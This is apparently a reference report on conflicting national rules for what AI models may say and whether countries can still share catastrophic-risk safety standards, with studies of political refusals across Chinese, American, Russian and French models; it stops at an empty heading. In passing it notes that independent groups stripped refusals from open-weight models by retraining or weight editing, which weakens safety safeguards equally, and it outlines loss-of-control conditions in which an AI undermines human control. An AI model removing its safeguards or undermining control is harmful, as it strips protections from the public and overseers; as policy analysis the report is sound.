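# Conflicting national requirements for AI values and the prospects for shared safety standards

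## What would it mean for countries to differ on AI values and agree on AI safety?

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek answer questions the way their developers have trained and configured them to, and governments have begun to tell developers what those answers should be. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) reports that Chinese rules require generated content to follow "socialist core values", while the Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. This report uses "value specification" to mean any rule, set by a government or a developer, on what a model may say, must refuse or must treat as true or good.

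Many governments also want protection against catastrophic harm from AI, but one country's rules can't fully provide it, because people can use or copy a model in other countries. A shared safety standard is a safeguard against such harm that two or more countries accept. It is an open question whether countries can share one while giving developers incompatible orders about politics. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (July 2024) argued that states will never fully align on one definition of AI safety but can still cooperate. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much they have to agree on.

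### Where a requirement enters a model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other material. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Post-training then adjusts those weights to shape how the model answers and what it refuses. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, instructions and filters. A value specification can enter at four points in this process.

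Developers can first shape a model by filtering its training data with keyword counts and lists of blocked websites, or with a classifier that scores each document. A model cannot repeat a fact missing from that data unless someone supplies it later, through further training or in the conversation. One government's filtering can also affect models built elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann point to Western models that censor themselves when users write in simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training. Developers use the same technique for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares how models trained with strong, weak and no filtering score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences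 added after training.

In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward answers that human raters prefer or that follow a written guideline. Whoever picks the raters or writes the guideline therefore influences how the model answers. China's internet regulator reportedly expects companies to prepare a list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, and the rest concern other subjects.

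The operator (the company that runs the service) can also put hidden instructions, called a "system prompt", before every conversation. These are very easy to edit, and edits to them apparently caused the sudden political shifts in Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. After the operator added a line instructing Grok to be more "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Hitler.

Filters on the running service come last. These are separate programs that check what the user types or what the model produces. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter caught the finished text.

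The ratings of cost and depth in this table follow Ball and Hackemann, who treat instructions and filters as one group.

| Place | What the developer changes | Cost and depth | Travels with published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The material the model learns from | Very high cost; fundamental | Yes |
| Post-training | The answers that training rewards | Moderate to high cost; persistent | Yes, though others can train it away |
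| Operator's instructions | Hidden text before each conversation | Negligible cost; superficial | No |
| Filters | A separate program that blocks or replaces text | Moderate cost; superficial | No |

The last column matters because of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses R1 as a case study, explaining that some of its political refusals come from the weights and others from filters on the servers behind DeepSeek's own app. Someone who downloads R1 avoids the filters but still gets the refusals in the weights. Independent groups have since reduced those refusals too, by further training or by editing the weights, and report that the model kept its reasoning ability. Safeguards against dangerous uses can be weakened in the same ways. Once the weights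 are public, the developer cannot recall them or force anyone to install a fix.

The method itself does not distinguish a political refusal from a safety refusal at any of the four points. Ball and Hackemann stress that the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also make it withhold a historical fact. If the two kinds of refusal can be separated, it has to be by the content of the requests.

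### The catastrophic risks

Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large-scale harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

With weapons, the worry is more that a model will coach someone through building one than that it will reveal a secret. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of the experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. It is uncertain how much this raises the real danger, since an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

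Cyberattacks raise a different difficulty because the skill of finding software flaws helps both attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. If AI systems refused all requests to find flaws, they would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system can undermine control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others dismiss the scenario entirely.

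### Forms of agreement

A treaty binds states under international law, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. It is the most formal option, but governments have several others.

A technical standard is a common specification for testing, measuring or describing a system. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols* (2026) argues for one in AI. According to the paper, laws set thresholds and provide enforcement, but without a common technical language, one jurisdiction may class a system as low risk while another classes it as high risk. The paper concedes that standards can become trade barriers when established companies capture them.

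Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's tests or certificates as equivalent to its own. This requires tests that others can repeat. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that methods for attacking and scoring models vary so much that outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce the results.

Countries can also pass separate national laws with similar effects, but the starting point is not encouraging. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes starkly different regimes in Canada, the EU, the UK and the US, with China's more different still, and finds that even the voluntary standards diverge. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes common principles, such as human oversight and monitoring after release, that each jurisdiction adapts, rather than uniform rules.

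The lightest form of agreement on AI safety is an incident channel, which governments use to warn each other of serious AI events. The United States and China agreed to set one up in late September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Their statements used different names for the technology. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text has "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). An incident channel can exist without one, because two governments can tell each other about an accident while disagreeing about what any model should say.

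### The overlap test

The more demanding forms do need some agreement about what models should answer. The following formulation, which is original to this reference, specifies exactly how much.

Let x be a request to a model. Each country i permits a set of answers to it, P_i(x). A refusal counts as an answer. Two countries i and j conflict at x when their sets share no answer:

P_i(x) ∩ P_j(x) = ∅

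Let H be the set of hazardous requests that a standard covers and, for each request in H, let S(x) be the answers the standard permits. A shared standard among n countries is possible when, for every x in H, the standard and all the national sets have an answer in common:

S(x) ∩ P_1(x) ∩ … ∩ P_n(x) ≠ ∅

For loss of control, it is better to treat x as a situation, such as an operator ordering the system to shut down, and the answers as the actions the system could take.

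Conflict in this sense is much narrower than difference. If one country permits ten answers and another permits only one of those ten, a developer can satisfy both by using that one. Requirements within a single country can also differ without conflicting. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying American risk-management guidance in Canada, finds that Canadian AI requirements mostly add to one another, so a company can comply with all of them at once, and identifies only four types of true conflict.

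Two prohibitions therefore never conflict as long as both countries let the model decline. A conflict can arise only if at least one government requires an answer. But relying on refusal has a drawback. Ball and Hackemann warn that developers may apply the strictest country's rules to all their users to avoid the expense of regional versions.

Bilateral agreements also do not guarantee a common standard. Suppose one country permits only answers a and b, another only b and c, and a third only a and c. Every pair shares an answer, but no answer is permitted in all three.

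Conflicting rules do not always stop a company from serving both countries. The company can change or withhold its service according to the user's location (geoblocking), and it can run the same model weights with different instructions and filters for each country. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do this for copies that others run.

Three requests show how the test works.

Countries may conflict over how an AI should answer questions about contested political events, such as the massacre at Tiananmen Square in 1989, which DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss, according to Ball and Hackemann. Suppose country A permits only a refusal or the official account, while country B requires an accurate account and treats evasion as a breach. Their sets of permitted responses do not overlap, so their requirements conflict. (If B merely allowed the accurate account, a refusal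 would satisfy both.) But no one can use the reply to cause mass casualties, so the request lies outside H and the condition for a shared standard does not apply to it.

It is hard to imagine a government requiring a public chatbot to give step-by-step help in making a pathogen spread more easily between people. A refusal therefore lies in every national set and in S(x), so the countries' requirements do not conflict. Countries may still differ over how much general biology the model can offer alongside the refusal. Cases are more difficult when the same answer could serve a health ministry or an attacker. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological attack. The test also covers only the rules, not how well models follow them, and a model required to refuse may still help a user who splits the task into innocent-looking steps.

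The last request is for mass political persuasion, such as ten thousand messages, each tailored to a particular voter. In one experiment with 76,977 participants, which Bengio and colleagues cite, AI systems shifted opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Evidence of such effects outside the laboratory was still limited at the end of 2025. Researchers distinguish manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness, from honest persuasion, but they disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Governments may also disagree about whether this request is ordinary campaigning or an attack on the state. Chatham House observed that China, more explicitly than Western governments, defines AI risks in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security.

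An overlap probably exists even here, since most governments would let a model decline the request. But they disagree about whether the request belongs in H. A country that protects political speech could comply with a standard that covers persuasion and still reject it, because S(x) would rule out answers that the country wants to keep lawful. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for agreement on a standard.

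The test rests on two assumptions that need evidence. One is that governments can agree on what belongs in H. A government that treats social stability as a safety issue could include the Tiananmen question in H, and the conflict between A and B would then make the standard impossible.

The other assumption is that training a model for one set of requests does not change how it handles the rest. The test treats each request as if a developer could set its answer separately. It is not clear that post-training works that way. Lin emphasises that it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable layer. If training a model to avoid a political subject also changed how it handles a request about pathogens, an effect known as spillover, two countries could pass the test on paper and still have models that are not equally safe.

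## What do governments require AI models to say or refuse?

Whether a model can give the same answer in two countries depends on what each country's rules require and who must follow them. China regulates AI services offered to the public. The main American requirement applies only to models that the federal government buys. The European Union mostly regulates harmful effects, such as discrimination and manipulation, and does not regulate political opinions.

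### China's content rules

China's basic law on generative AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023 and available in English from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. It applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Universities and companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public are exempt.

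Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold the twelve official "core socialist values", which include patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, promotes terrorism or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination and make their output more accurate. The Measures do not specify what a model should do when an accurate statement harms the nation's image.

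In China, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can impose the penalties in the country's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. An app that only calls a model already on file registers with a local office instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps by 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of February were 796 and 481, according to Digital Policy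 Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), so filings rose by more than half in eight months and registrations almost doubled.

Foreign companies go through the same procedure. By early November 2026, Apple had completed a filing that extended its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline alongside the Chinese business news report *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (Yicai, 2026). *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (TechNode, 2026) describes a new page where developers can submit compliance declarations for their own apps.

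China's rules may become more explicit. In July 2026 the regulator invited comments on a draft revision of the country's general internet rules. The draft would require every internet information service to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and the core socialist values. A new section on AI-based services would ban using algorithms to disrupt online public opinion, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

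### How China tests a model

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to check a model against these values, which the Measures do not do. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the final text into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction ties it to the filing procedure, so a company that wants to launch a public service has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

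The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
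| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

None of the 31 names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit could cover some requests for help with an attack. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in these documents it also covers politics. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft standard on training data, the draft's definition of safety includes censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Chinese and foreign officials could therefore agree to cooperate on "AI safety" while having quite different risks in mind.

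Testing uses three banks of questions, which the provider must update at least once a month. The main bank contains at least 2,000 questions that probe the 31 risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them and judge the answers by hand, then use software to judge another sample of at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. (The regulator reportedly expects far more in practice.) The third contains at least 500 questions that it should answer. These must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of these two banks. A model passes only if it meets all three conditions:

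- safe answers ÷ answers tested ≥ 90%
- refusals ÷ questions it should refuse ≥ 95%
- refusals ÷ questions it should answer ≤ 5%

Suppose testers use the smallest permitted samples. A model gives 912 safe answers to 1,000 questions (91.2%) in each check of the main bank, and refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). Both results pass. But the model also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), so it fails, because the limit is 15.

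A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse to talk about China. The main text is even stricter and requires the model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. Such a duty can create a conflict between countries. The standard does not list the actual questions, so it doesn't show whether a model should refuse or answer one about Tiananmen Square.

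The 90% rule applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a provider whose model falls short has to change the model itself. The standard also bars providers from using a training data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Both rules lead providers to build the political requirements into the model's weights, which is where spillover would arise.

The same rule tolerates up to 100 unsafe answers in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for insulting remarks about people from a particular province, but no government would want a model that helped with a pathogen one time in ten. A safeguard against catastrophic harm would need a much stricter threshold, even if it used the same method.

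China answers the charge that it imposes an ideology mainly by appealing to sovereignty. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and to obey local law when they supply AI abroad. The Interim Measures also present their rules as protecting national security and the public interest. This argument concerns who may set the values and does not deny that the rules promote official values, which Article 4 of the Measures does openly.

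### The American federal rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, prohibits a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

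The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB's director repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" (Vought, 2025). The memorandum covers any language model that an agency procures, except in national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to apply the principles. Agencies that use a model under a free open-source licence need only check it against the principles.

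A vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy; a summary document on the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, filters, bias test results and any training done outside the United States. It can ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. An agency could therefore learn that a model was changed to meet Chinese or European requirements, but the memorandum does not make that a ground for rejecting it.

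Unlike the Chinese standard, M-26-04 sets no pass rate. It suggests testing methods such as prompt pairs, in which a tester makes matching requests about opposing political subjects and compares the answers. Agencies must make compliance with its requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor must then pay to decommission the model. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

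Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and they have applied the principles differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause that bars models from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. The contractor must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias and verify compliance every year. If it fails to fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system. The clause does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

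*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memorandum that makes compliance mandatory across the military but lets each branch adapt the contract wording.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has softened the wording of its AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its draft, and the phrase "unbiased AI principles" was one of the points in dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on 19 October drops most uses of that phrase, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause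 caps their liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the model at any time. A company selling the same model to the GSA and the Energy Department therefore faces two versions of the neutrality rule.

The order restricts which AI models federal agencies can buy, but a company can still sell the same model to anyone else. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) overstates the order's reach by describing it as a prohibition on models that incorporate or promote concepts such as DEI, critical race theory and systemic racism.

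The administration replies that it is removing ideology. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. The administration accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but claims a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. It also lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the judgements they have built in. These arguments are reasonable for truth-seeking but less convincing for neutrality, because DEI is the only ideology the order names, and its definition of DEI covers contested social theories as well as factual distortions.

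### The federal dispute with the states

On the day OMB issued its memorandum, Trump signed another executive order, this one against state AI laws. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". It also directs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides those laws.

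The order singles out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the administration says could force a model to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The original version of the law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It had no rule about how a chatbot should answer factual questions.

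The federal and Colorado requirements could still conflict. Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults accurately, but its scores lead the lender to refuse one ethnic group far more often. If a court found that effect unlawful, the lender might have to adjust the scores. The administration could say this alters a truthful output, while Colorado could reply that it regulates the lending decision rather than the model's prediction. An executive order alone cannot settle the dispute, because only Congress or the courts can displace a state law.

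### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It does not require models to avoid listed political subjects or repeat an official account of events.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems that do such harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A one-sided answer about politics would not normally meet this definition. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

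Other duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and systems intended to influence how people vote. Mass political persuasion can therefore be lawful in the EU if the provider meets the requirements. Providers of these systems must look for and address biases in their training data that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Public bodies and some private users must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. The Act sets no numerical pass rate, and providers assess their own compliance for most of these uses. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

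These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses named here, but it proposed no change to the ban on manipulation.

The EU answers the charge of ideology by citing its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which already binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Charter also expresses values, but it protects speech that criticises the authorities, and people can rely on it in court.

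### India and Vietnam

In March 2024, India's IT ministry advised platforms to ensure that their AI models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. India had no general AI law at the time. Shortly before the advisory, a minister had complained about how Google's Gemini answered when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The first version of the advisory also told companies to seek permission before releasing under-tested models. The ministry dropped that demand within two weeks and asked for warning labels instead.

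The advisory builds on India's IT Rules of 2021, which prohibit content that threatens the country's unity, integrity or sovereignty. There is no standard test, but a platform that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. The minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, defended the government's position on grounds of reliability. He argued that platforms have a legal duty to be safe and trustworthy, and that apologising for an unreliable model does not excuse a breach. This argument is hard to apply to the Gemini case because whether a politician is a fascist is largely a matter of judgement.

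Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, effective March 2026. The law prohibits using AI to deceive or manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm, much as the EU does. It also prohibits fake content that could seriously threaten national security or public order, which is closer to the Chinese rules. The government presents the law as human-centred. How restrictive it becomes will depend on what officials regard as fake and as a threat.

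### Where the requirements contradict each other

Most of these requirements are compatible, and some even overlap. The Chinese standard, the EU's high-risk rules and the Energy Department's clause all call for checks for discrimination.

The requirements conflict most clearly over facts that embarrass the Chinese state, such as how many people died in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Under the Chinese standard, models should answer questions about history, but an answer that harms the national image counts as unsafe. An American agency's contract requires historical accuracy. If officials in China would accept no accurate answer, a single model could meet both requirements only by refusing. The Chinese test allows a few refusals, but the US government would be unlikely to consider a model neutral if it declined only the questions that embarrass one government.

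A developer can satisfy both rules with two versions of a model, because the American rule covers only federal purchases and the Chinese rule covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. The two versions would probably need different weights, because China tests the model's raw output.

India governs Arunachal Pradesh and China claims it, so a model that assigns the territory to either country risks breaking the other's rules. But India does not require an answer, and the Chinese test allows a model to refuse up to 5% of the questions that it should answer. A single model could therefore decline this question in both countries, as long as it does not refuse too many others that the test expects it to answer.

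The dispute between Washington and Colorado is harder to avoid in one respect, because both governments have authority in the same place.

The table applies the overlap test to these cases. The verdicts are this reference's own reading of the rules.

| Subject | Requirements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions with unequal effects on groups | Colorado's original law: prevent unlawful discrimination. Federal order of December 2025: oppose laws that alter truthful outputs | Possible real contradiction; separate versions would not help within Colorado |
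| Facts that embarrass the Chinese state | China: answer without harming the national image. US agencies: historical accuracy | Contradiction for one model if China accepts no accurate answer; two versions can comply |
| Criticism of Communist Party rule | China: refuse content that incites subversion. US Energy Department: do not disfavour a viewpoint by default | Probable contradiction for one model; two versions can comply |
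| The India–China border | India: no threat to its territorial integrity. China: no harm to national unity | One model can comply by declining, within China's 5% limit |
| Harmful manipulation | EU and Vietnam: prohibited | One model can comply by declining |
| Discrimination | China, EU and US Energy Department: test for bias or prevent it | One model can largely comply, though definitions differ |

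## How differently do models from different countries behave?

The rules conflict most clearly over Chinese politics, and researchers have found the largest differences between models on that same subject.

### Refusals and errors about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages blocked by the government. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

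When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

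These models are old, since Pan and Xu tested seven of the nine in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. But in *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in models from July 2026. They asked the models for social media posts promoting 50 uncontroversial claims (such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics) and 50 well-documented claims critical of China (such as that it has detained Uyghurs en masse). The table shows how often some of the models wrote the post without weakening the claim.

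| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | US | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 70% | 83% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96% | 98% |

Surprisingly, GLM 5.2 treated criticism of China much as Google's model did, even though its developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company like the others. Kimi scored low at least partly because its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China with a separate content filter. Quelle and colleagues tested only in English, and Chinese models can behave differently in Chinese.

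### The same request in different places

A high refusal rate doesn't show whether a model avoids Chinese politics in particular or politics in general. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using requests from an ordinary citizen about 18 policy issues, such as pension reform and online speech. Each request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities, in the cities of a foreign democracy and in invented towns. Only the city names and the name of the government differed. All the requests concerned lawful, non-violent activity.

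The four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. The four US-developed models refused 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3% of these same groups. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels when the same petition was in China. The Chinese models treated foreign and invented places almost alike, so they were reacting to China, not to real places in general.

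Half the requests were for help organising other people, for example in a petition, boycott or strike. The other half were for help with something the user would do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. Organising raised the refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points in the Chinese models and 14.5 in the American ones. Even when the user supported the government, the Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise support, compared with 23.6% of requests to express it. Opposing the government raised refusals by 15.0 points, a smaller effect than organising.

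This resembles how China has censored social media. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together to act. The models were less selective and also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised the government. When asked to classify the requests, three of the four models correctly labelled 95.2% of those that merely criticised, so they refused some criticism that they could recognise as unlikely to mobilise anyone.

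The averages hide large differences between companies:

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Effect of organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |

The place strongly affected refusals in all four Chinese models, but organising had no effect on DeepSeek's. Organising a non-political event, such as a charity book drive, also raised refusals by 8 points. Organising mattered more in political requests, but after accounting for having only four Chinese models, Liu and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason (p = 0.26). The effect of the place is therefore much better established than the effect of organising.

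The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese. The effect of organising barely changed, but the gap between requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 points in English to 18.4 in Chinese. One reason is that the models deflected more often, giving heavily qualified or partial help or pointing the user to official channels instead of refusing outright. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap to 32.3 points, still about half the English figure. These results are preliminary because two AI reviewers coded the answers and nobody has yet settled their disagreements.

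Other researchers have seen similar evasions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes Chinese models that reframe sensitive images instead of refusing to discuss them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both refusals and evasive answers on Taiwan's sovereignty. A test that counts only refusals will therefore make some models look more open than they are.

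### The broad comparison between countries

Liu and colleagues also asked whether Chinese models are unusually strict about politics in general. They compared 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging an election or staging a coup, with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. For the non-political requests, the Chinese models refused 100% and the American models 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points. The political gap was 18.4 points larger, which is coincidentally the same number as in the Chinese-language experiment.

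That difference could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them produce a difference at least as large as the actual split between Chinese and American models. This gives p = 0.243, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference also depends heavily on two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, which refused only 20.7% of the political requests. Without them, it falls to −0.9 points. There is strong evidence that Chinese models are stricter about China, but only weak evidence that this extends to politics everywhere.

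Even the strong result cannot show that regulation caused the difference, because the researchers could change the place in a request but could not randomly assign models to countries. Chinese and American models differ in their training data, their safety training and their developers' commercial aims, as well as in the laws their developers must obey. The American models were also stricter about China than about other places, by 22.9 points, although China's content rules bind only companies that serve the public there. Subtracting this from the Chinese models' gap leaves about 39 points specific to the Chinese models, and some of those could still come from their training data.

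### Russian and French models

Some models from outside China are also more guarded about their own country. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined about 156,000 answers from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures. Each model received the requests in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported.

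Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused to answer most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Some refusals were stock replies. For example, when asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT said that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. Baidu's model seldom refused but often left out things that most other models mentioned, such as accusations of crimes.

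Mistral, the French model, refused to answer more often than most Western models, especially in Arabic. Some of its refusals may reflect ignorance more than caution, since the researchers counted some answers in which a model said it did not know the person as refusals. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

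These differences are smaller than those in the other studies, partly because the questions were milder. The models refused only 3.3% of them overall. The omissions are harder to interpret because Noels and colleagues counted a fact as missing from a model's answer if at least 80% of the models mentioned it and that model didn't, and most of the models were Western. The models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current Russian or French models.

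### Reticence and bias in American models

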